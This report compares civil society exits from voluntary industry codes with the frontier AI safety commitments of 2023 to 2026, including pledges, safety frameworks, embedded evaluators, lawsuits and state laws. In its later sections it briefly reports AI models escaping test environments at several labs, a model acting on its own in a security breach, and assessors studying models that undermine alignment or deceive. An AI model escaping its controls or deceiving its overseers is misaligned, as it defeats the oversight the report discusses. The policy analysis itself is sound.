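All three fields later adopted binding rules, though some of these rules covered only part of the original dispute. The dates make it hard to attribute the rules to the walkouts.

| Exit | Binding rules that came later | What had already happened, or happened separately |
|---|---|---|
| Global Witness, 2011 | EU regulation of 2017 on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from conflict areas | The US had legislated on the same four minerals in 2010 |
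| | EU ban on Russian diamonds, from January 2024 | Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |
| Public health groups, 2015 | Ireland's Public Health (Alcohol) Act of 2018 | Ireland had published its plan for the bill in February 2015 |
| | Minimum alcohol prices in Scotland, from May 2018 | Scotland had passed the law in 2012, but the industry fought it in court |
| Greenpeace International, 2018 | EU deforestation regulation of 2023 | The EU had adopted rules against illegal timber in 2010 |

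The mineral rules don't cover diamonds. They require companies to investigate their suppliers, which is close to what Global Witness now asks of diamond companies, but the group was already campaigning for such laws before it left the Kimberley Process in 2011. The ban on Russian diamonds was introduced for a reason unrelated to its exit.

The health groups wanted the EU to act on alcohol, but the laws in the table are national. The Commission did promise in 2021 to propose health warnings for alcohol labels by the end of 2023, but it missed that date. Ireland and Scotland were working on stricter rules before the groups resigned. The resignations may have encouraged politicians there, though nothing in the timing suggests they did.

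The forest case has the most plausible link between a walkout and later regulation. The 2023 regulation bans EU sales of wood and several other commodities from land deforested after 2020. Companies can use certificates as evidence but must still check their supply chains themselves. After leaving the FSC, Greenpeace argued for this kind of law and warned against letting certification take its place.

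However, the EU's 2010 timber rules had already treated certificates as evidence rather than proof. WWF, a conservation group that stayed in the FSC, also campaigned for the new deforestation regulation. Leaving the FSC may have made Greenpeace's argument more consistent, but groups could make the same argument while still members. The dispute continued after the regulation passed, and EU legislators have postponed its start more than once.

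### Experiments on displacement

The case for leaving often depends on the claim that voluntary codes displace public regulation. Some of the best evidence for this claim comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), which used experiments to examine how voters, activists and government officials reacted to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. All three groups can create demand for environmental regulation. The researchers reached the activists with help from the conservation group Audubon.

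Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter government rules. The effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined.

The result for activists suggests that a code can weaken demand for law among the people who would normally campaign for it, as well as among the officials they lobby. A group that helps to write a code could therefore come to want legislation less. This doesn't always happen, as the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology pressed governments for stronger rules while belonging to the Partnership on AI. But those are large organisations with lawyers and long-standing positions, and smaller groups may find it harder to do both.

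The finding about full participation helps to explain some of the technology cases. No company is on record as adopting the 2016 facial recognition recommendations, so they would be expected to have displaced little law. The EU's code for general-purpose AI attracted most of the large providers and could have displaced a great deal of law if the AI Act had not already existed.

It also follows that a company's refusal to join may do more to keep legislation on the agenda than a critic's exit, which fits what happened to Do Not Track in California.

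Malhotra and colleagues studied environmental programmes, and their experiments recorded people's answers rather than votes in a legislature. Real officials hear from lobbyists and critics over months or years. The experiments also did not test whether a walkout restores support for legislation. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by describing the same code to everyone, telling a random half that the consumer groups had quit, and comparing support for legislation between the two halves.

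### How companies can volunteer just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, developed a model of why companies might offer a modest code. They treat politics rather like a market that consumers can enter, at a cost. In simplified form, events happen in this order:

1. Companies decide how far to restrain themselves, knowing that a law is possible.
2. Consumers look at what the companies have done and decide whether to organise and lobby, which takes time and money.
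3. If consumers organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Otherwise the voluntary measures stand.

Companies can anticipate the later steps when they take the first. They can offer less than a law would require, because consumers will also consider what it would take to get that law passed.

Let *W* be what the law would be worth to consumers, *V* the value to them of the voluntary measures and *K* the cost of organising politically. Consumers will organise only if *W* − *V* is greater than *K*. The smallest offer that keeps them from organising is therefore *V* = *W* − *K*.

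Suppose, for illustration, that a law would be worth $80 million to consumers and that organising to get it would cost them $30 million. If companies do nothing, consumers organise, because they gain $50 million by doing so. If companies volunteer measures worth $50 million, a law would add only $30 million, so consumers would gain nothing after paying to organise. The companies have then avoided the law by offering five-eighths of its value. They would have to offer $70 million if organising cost only $10 million, and nothing if it cost $80 million or more.

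In this model, companies deter consumers from entering politics by making them better off, so that they have less to gain from it. By contrast, a company usually keeps out a rival business by making entry look unprofitable, for example by building so much capacity that a newcomer would have to sell at a loss.

In the example, consumers end up with $50 million whether they accept the voluntary measures or pay $30 million to win the law, so they lose nothing if the code displaces the law. This is a reason to doubt that every code that prevents a law is bad for the public. But the conclusion depends on consumers knowing what the code is worth and companies keeping their promises. Neither was a safe assumption for the facial recognition recommendations.

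The model also assumes that companies can act together. In practice, each company would prefer its competitors to pay for the measures that prevent legislation.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory with data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation and found that companies reduced their releases as that threat grew. This supports the idea that organised pressure from outside a scheme can improve what companies do voluntarily. It is less convincing as evidence that the threat motivated them, because places with many conservationists may differ in other ways. Lyon noted in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that companies may also cut pollution voluntarily to save money, since pollution can be a symptom of inefficient production.

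### What the model implies about leaving

A walkout could matter in Maxwell and colleagues' framework, although they did not model one. If a group leaves and tells the public that a code thought to be worth $50 million is worth only $35 million, a law would then appear to add $45 million, which is more than the $30 million cost of organising, so lobbying becomes worthwhile. If leaving frees staff to organise supporters, it also reduces *K*, and companies would have to improve their offer to prevent lobbying.

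A walkout might also increase the demand for law by making the code worse. If companies remove protections once the critics have gone, *V* falls and people have more reason to lobby, but they have only the weaker code until a law passes. In the worked example at the start, that loss of protection was the main drawback of leaving.

A group might achieve the first two effects without leaving. It can criticise a code publicly while remaining a member, and a well-funded group can lobby while attending meetings. The case for leaving is strongest when membership makes the group's public criticism less believable or when meetings take up most of its available staff time.

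*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) comes closer to modelling a protest. In its model, activists can start and maintain a boycott, which is costly. When there is no public regulator, they boycott a company to push it into self-regulation. When there is a regulator, the company regulates itself to pre-empt public rules, and activists boycott it to make those rules more likely.

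This fits the reasoning of groups that leave in the hope of a law. But a walkout usually threatens only a company's reputation, while a boycott threatens its sales. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* also reports that self-regulation can save administrative expenses but leads to delays.

### A decade of multistakeholder schemes

MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, spent ten years studying schemes in which companies and civil society groups set standards together. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 of these schemes, including the FSC and the Global Network Initiative, the only one specific to technology. The researchers interviewed hundreds of people and analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules and policies, according to MSI Integrity's *A Decade of Research Finds Systemic Failures* (2020).

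"Not Fit-for-Purpose", MSI Integrity's 2020 report, examined 40 initiatives in which companies and civil society groups set standards together. It concluded that these initiatives can build trust and help participants learn, but should not be relied on to protect human rights. Almost a third had no way for individuals or communities to bring complaints. Of the 20 oldest, only five had, in the previous five years, directly measured their effects on the people they were supposed to protect. Civil society groups generally needed companies' support to pass important reforms, and slow procedures used up their limited resources.

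MSI Integrity also describes how displacement probably happens. More than three-quarters of the schemes in its database use words such as "sustainable", "fair" or "responsible" in their names or mission statements, though their standards may cover much less than those words suggest. Few policymakers or consumers have the time or expertise to check, so they may think a scheme has dealt with a problem that its standard hardly mentions.

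The review supports both sides of the argument about walking out. Some groups have left schemes because of inaction, ineffectiveness or the resources the schemes took up. MSI Integrity thinks this wider retreat has let corporate interests increasingly dominate the field, as critics of walking out would predict. But MSI Integrity's *1. Influence* also describes renewed campaigning for public regulation, as supporters of walking out would hope.

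These are broad judgements about many schemes over many years. MSI Integrity did not compare schemes that lost their critics with similar ones that kept them, so the review can't show that exits caused either change. Disappointment with voluntary standards could have led groups both to leave schemes and to campaign for laws.

No published study appears to measure the effects of civil society exits directly. The closest, *Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?*, follows 15,853 businesses that joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary programme on corporate responsibility, between 2000 and 2015. Small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than larger, publicly traded ones, and late joiners were more likely to leave than early ones. Firms in countries with a local network were less likely to leave. The researchers did not examine whether standards or laws changed after firms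 left, and findings about small firms dropping out are weak evidence about campaign groups that resign in protest.

### When a voluntary scheme leads to law

Voluntary schemes can also help to produce binding rules. MSI Integrity accepts that they may contribute to policy reform if their standards are strong enough, but warns that otherwise they may promote only positions that suit companies. At least 16 of the 23 national action plans governments had published on business and human rights referred to such schemes. These references show that the schemes influence policy, but a government could mention a scheme either as a model for legislation or as a reason not to legislate.

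The Maritime Anti-Corruption Network, a group of shipping companies that works against bribery, is a clearer example. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, says the network became able to change government legislation because it had permanent resources and strongly committed participants. In Argentina, the network helped bring about new rules for inspecting ships' cargo holds. The earlier inspections had given officials opportunities to demand bribes.

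Shipping companies had good reason to want those rules, which restricted the officials who were asking for money. Facial recognition companies had no such reason to support an opt-in law that would restrict their own products. So the network is weak evidence that companies will use a voluntary code to prepare for rules they dislike.

The Kimberley Process offers better evidence on that point. Governments, diamond companies and campaigners agreed on a certification system, and participating countries then made it binding on traders through their own laws. The agreement included legislation from the start instead of relying on a voluntary promise to become law later. But those laws kept the agreement's narrow definition of a conflict diamond.

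These examples are consistent with the experiments, because a code can reduce demand for a law soon after companies adopt it and still make the law easier to write years later by supplying definitions and inspection methods. Which effect matters more depends on how long the code delays the law and how good the code is when legislators copy it.

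## Frontier AI safety commitments and the groups around them, 2023 to 2026

Civil society groups could walk out of the earlier codes because they had been invited to take part. Companies and governments have written nearly all the safety commitments for frontier AI, the most capable AI models, without such groups. These commitments are voluntary promises by developers to test, secure, report on or hold back their models. A few outside organisations now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they assess models and safety practices rather than negotiate rules.

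### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of safety promises to the Biden administration. The promises were non-binding and applied only to future models more powerful than those already available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. Eight more companies joined in September, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the main duties:

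- test models before release, using both internal and external testers;
- invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders;
- label AI-generated content with watermarks or other technology;
- share information about risks and vulnerabilities.

Civil society groups had no formal role in drawing up the pledges. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* reports that administration officials drew up the terms in consultation with technology leaders, and that the companies may already have been following most of them. Nobody was assigned to check compliance, and the pledges themselves carried no penalty. The FTC could in theory have treated a broken promise as deception, but it's hard to prove that a company has failed to invest in security.

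Some advocates welcomed the pledges anyway. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, strongly supported them in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped they would lead to something binding. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) also presented them as a first step, describing an administration that works with companies while it "moves urgently on regulatory action".

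An executive order that autumn legally required developers of certain powerful models to notify the federal government when training them and to share the results of safety tests, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* explained. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the requirement lasted less than 15 months.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score 16 companies (the original 15 and Apple, which joined in 2024) on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this measure, and 11 of them scored zero.

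This method counts only the work that companies disclose, and they have the most reason to keep quiet about security. A company that scores zero may therefore have done work it didn't disclose. Outsiders can't tell, and the pledges gave nobody the right to find out.

### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

Governments next asked companies to write safety rules for themselves. In 2023, at the United Kingdom's request, six leading companies published descriptions of how they assessed and reduced risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. The signatories included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said leading companies had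 also committed not to develop or deploy models whose risks "cannot be sufficiently mitigated".

On paper, this went much further than the 2023 pledges, because it could stop a product. Companies carry it out through documents usually called frontier safety frameworks, which tend to work like this:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving serious help to somebody building a biological weapon.
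2. It sets a threshold for that capability and tests its models against it during development.
3. As a model approaches the threshold, the company strengthens its security and other safeguards.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, it holds the model back.

The company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Even a framework that requires almost nothing can therefore satisfy the promise to publish one.

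Civil society groups were not parties to the Seoul commitments and had no vote on the frameworks. The signatories did agree to explain "how, if at all" they involved civil society, governments and others in assessing risks and checking compliance. On a literal reading, a company could keep that promise by reporting that it had involved none of them.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries to grade the 12 frameworks that companies published after the summit. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%. Companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The grades cover the written frameworks and don't measure whether companies followed them. Standards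 from older industries may also be harsh on a field this young. But a framework that doesn't specify when a company would pause development does little to carry out the promise Donelan described.

Anthropic had been an exception. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The Center for AI Safety still held this against the company nine months later, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). The usual argument for such a change is that a careful developer that pauses alone only lets less careful ones overtake it. This argument may be right, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the commitment in 2023.

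Nobody fined Anthropic for the change, and investors don't seem to have minded much. In November it raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic did eventually hold back, at a time and for a period that it chose. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

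Even when a threshold is precise, someone has to decide whether a model has crossed it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined how Anthropic had judged the risk of AI automating its own research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold by then. They had seen a private version of the risk report and other internal data, without which only Anthropic could have judged whether the threshold had been crossed.

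### The White House accord of September 2026

The next round of promises came after the escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, and a similar incident at Meta. On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 pledges, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should establish:

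- **Internal controls** to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) in training and in use, and to keep it from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from the auditors and the internal teams, and to make sure the company acts on them.

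The arrangement resembles financial auditing, except that accountants work to detailed standards that already exist, while the frontier AI signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish their own. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, much as in 2023.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to convene the board committee. These dates are also voluntary,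 and none of them sets a deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who reports two years later.

The accord has no specified penalty for breaking it. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it. When he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, a strange omission for an agreement made up of public promises.

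The federal government could check the companies itself, but outsiders would have trouble following its work. The White House has not published its framework for evaluating frontier models, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards were also asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

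No civil society group signed the accord, and the published accounts of the September and December meetings mention only companies and officials. But Trump told reporters that the White House was considering a 10-person AI safety committee. It could include outsiders if the White House wanted them.

People at the signing disagreed about whether the accord was meant to lead to law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start. But Duball described it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump still opposed. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center answered that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.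 The accord may be an unusually open case of a voluntary code displacing law, because the president who promoted it also argued that companies should police themselves.

### A standards body on the Wall Street model

Two weeks before the accord, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had called for an organisation to test the most powerful systems before their public release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that oversees American stockbrokers. Hassabis wrote that funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because the body would need excellent technical staff and a lot of computing power. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported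 no seats for civil society groups and no agreement on how to proceed.

The comparison with FINRA leaves out the federal law that gives FINRA its power. Most brokers who deal with the public must join, so expulsion can end a broker's business. Unless Congress passed a similar rule for AI, a developer that disliked a test result could leave the new body and release its model anyway.

The most prominent complaint about participation came from another company's head, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere. He accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails and said the dispute was about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Consumer groups could have made the same objection to the facial recognition talks, but Gomez had a commercial interest in making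 it, since testing that a large developer can easily afford may be a heavy burden for a smaller one.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders have the most secure role in arrangements that let independent assessors work inside a company. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team that would verify its safety practices and report incidents. He cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and committed Anthropic to giving this access whether or not other developers did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged to do the same.

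Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun working with a team from METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company promised that METR would publish its risk assessments, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

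OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor and host | Access | Right to publish | What the company can do |
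|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Its risk assessments | Require redactions, but not veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Its findings, and the conditions and limits of its work | Redact confidential information, ask for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing internal alignment tests | Its own assessment | Redact confidential information, ask for delay |
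| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | An agreed scope | Their own findings | Redact confidential information, ask for delay |

Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment, or that of their successors, during training and when OpenAI uses them internally. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential to the deal. Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

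NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot's terms much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Apollo itself had argued on 29 September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that assessors needed access equivalent to an employee's, because testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Seven weeks later it accepted less. That may have been sensible for a pilot, and the new terms do cover training, but it also shows that OpenAI sets the conditions for access.

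In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord asks only for an external auditor or evaluator, without specifying how much that person should see. If Mowshowitz is right, the weak promise made by OpenAI and five other companies gave OpenAI an easy way to retreat from its own stronger promise.

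METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

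EFF had left the Global Network Initiative because companies could not show it certain information. METR did see the evidence, so it can vouch for its conclusions, but the public has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

How far METR deserves that trust is disputed. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, that METR is too small, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

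The point about ties weakened somewhat in November, when METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and reported the redactions. The point about revocation still applies, because Anthropic's arrangement with METR rests on Anthropic's own commitment, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

None of these assessors is really a civil society group in the sense of the earlier cases. METR is a non-profit, but it measures what models can do and does not negotiate for consumers or anyone else. Goodfire is a company. People would notice if these assessors left in protest, but they don't represent a constituency that would leave with them.

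### Protest without a seat

Groups with no formal role in the commitments could not withdraw from them, so in 2026 they protested in other ways. The Center for AI Safety organised a public statement against Anthropic on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. In the statement, published in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while racing to build it first. The center also accused the company of weakening its safety policy in February and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

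More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The coalition's breadth attracted attention but limited what its members could ask for together. People who want AI to speed up and people who want it to stop can agree that one company should not dominate it, but they would find it much harder to agree on a bill.

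The same center had praised Anthropic and six other companies for their pledges in 2023. It had supported those pledges but was never a party to them, so it had no membership to resign. Instead, it targeted Anthropic's reputation with investors, which the company needed that week for its share offering. The offering went ahead anyway and set a record.

A lawsuit puts more direct pressure on companies. On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the parent of xAI's business, in San Francisco Superior Court. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) describes the suit's targets as advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

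The legal argument relies on California's unfair competition law. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups allege that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms. Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property, and California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation's diverted staff time can count as such a loss.

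A court order halting five of the world's largest AI developers would be extraordinary, and the plaintiffs are far from getting one. But the companies have to answer a complaint in court, unlike a resignation letter, which they could ignore. The plaintiffs also cite the companies' own warnings that AI might one day destroy humanity as evidence against them.

OpenAI faces a narrower class action over the Hugging Face breach. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm brought it under California's computer crime law. Duball reports that they argue OpenAI can't use the model having acted on its own as a defence. A case about one break-in is easier to prove than one against the whole industry, though winning it would restrict much less.

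Other groups have asked governments to act. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in October, in *AISN #83*, that a campaign called Team Human had begun demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Both demands go well beyond the accord, and no company could meet them alone.

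The people who walked out in 2026 were employees. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said AI might kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out. Unlike the advocates of 2015, they had worked at the companies they criticised. But they spoke only for themselves, and their employers could replace them.

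### State laws and the fight to override them

Three states have turned parts of the voluntary commitments into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

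Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the accord, companies should hire an auditor a year earlier, but only the Illinois law requires annual audits.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write the kind of framework that companies promised in Seoul, and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow the framework it has published.

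But the company still decides what goes into the framework. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, but does not forbid it from weakening the framework. A company can therefore lawfully drop a promise to pause, as long as it explains the change before the promise falls due. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for these companies, given that Anthropic raised about 80,000 times that amount in November.

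Civil society groups had a larger role in this law than in any of the voluntary commitments. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 53, named three advocacy organisations as its sponsors: Encode, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project. They did not have to leave a voluntary code to sponsor the bill, because nobody had offered them a role in one.

Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could undo much of this. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the surest way to override the three laws is still an act of Congress.

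In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

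In September the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI policy and called consensus "elusive". Democrats won back control of Congress in November and stressed the need to regulate AI. They could make the states' rules national or replace them with weaker ones, and Trump, who opposes new AI safety rules, could veto either.

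## What the earlier exits predict for frontier AI commitments

Critics left technology codes six times between 2013 and 2025, and companies left once, when the Digital Advertising Alliance quit Do Not Track. Seven cases are too few for statistical analysis but enough to rule out some expectations.

| Exit | Together? | Fallback rule | What the leavers did next | Fate of the code | Later law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
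| Jonathan Mayer, Do Not Track, July 2013 | Alone | None, though browser makers could act on their own | Worked on a list of cookies for browsers to block | Drafting ended in 2019; hardly anyone used it | California made websites obey a similar signal from 2020 |
| Digital Advertising Alliance, Do Not Track, September 2013 | As a coalition, but two member bodies stayed | None, though browser makers could act on their own | Promised a forum of its own | Drafting ended in 2019; hardly anyone used it | California made websites obey a similar signal from 2020 |
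| EFF, Global Network Initiative, October 2013 | Alone | None | Offered advice from outside | Continued and expanded | None traced to the exit |
| Nine advocates, facial recognition talks, June 2015 | Together | No federal rule; Illinois and Texas law applied either way | Several defended the Illinois act in 2016 | Trade associations finished a weaker text; no company is on record as adopting it | Stricter state laws, mostly for other reasons |
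| NYU Stern centre, Global Network Initiative, February 2016 | Alone | None | Published its criticisms | Admitted seven telecom companies | None traced to the exit |
| Access Now, Partnership on AI, October 2020 | Alone | None | Campaigned for an EU ban on biometric surveillance | Gained members; companies adopted some guidance | Partial bans in the EU's AI Act |
| Reporters Without Borders, EU code for general-purpose AI, April 2025 | Alone | The AI Act binds companies anyway | Criticised the code publicly | Experts finished a stronger text; most large providers signed | The AI Act came first |

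### Patterns that hold up

None of the six codes ended because a critic left. In each case, the remaining parties finished the text or kept the organisation going. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough forecast from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. By this rule, the chance that a code survives the next critic's exit is (6 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or 88%. Including three exits from other industries, where the diamond and timber schemes carried on and the EU alcohol forum did not, lowers the chance to (8 + 1) ÷ (9 + 2), or 82%.

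These figures group all exits together, though five of the six critics in the table left individually. The alcohol forum, which existed to get two sides talking, lost most of one side at once. The facial recognition talks also lost their advocates together, but trade associations could write a document without them. So for any code, it is more useful to ask whether the people who remain can still do its job. A code that survives may still go largely unused, as Do Not Track shows.

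It's harder to say whether texts get worse after critics leave, because drafting continued in only three of the cases. Do Not Track ended with practices that websites "may claim" to follow. The facial recognition text lost several protections. The EU code improved, but a binding law backed it, and legislators who had negotiated that law were complaining in writing. This one exception isn't enough to establish a rule, but it fits Kaminski's argument that companies bargain seriously when the alternative is worse for them.

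A third idea is that an exit matters most when the groups that leave have another venue, such as a state legislature. The table clearly shows that an open legislature mattered, but it gives little evidence that leaving did. The groups that left had some success with legislatures in Illinois in 2016 and in Brussels after 2020, but groups that had never left did the same work alongside them.

Companies' refusals are easier to link to later laws. California's Attorney General cited businesses' own admissions that they ignored Do Not Track when he made a similar signal compulsory. No similar document links any critic's exit in the table to a law.

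### If advocacy groups refuse a seat on the standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies have not explained how the body would enforce its standards.

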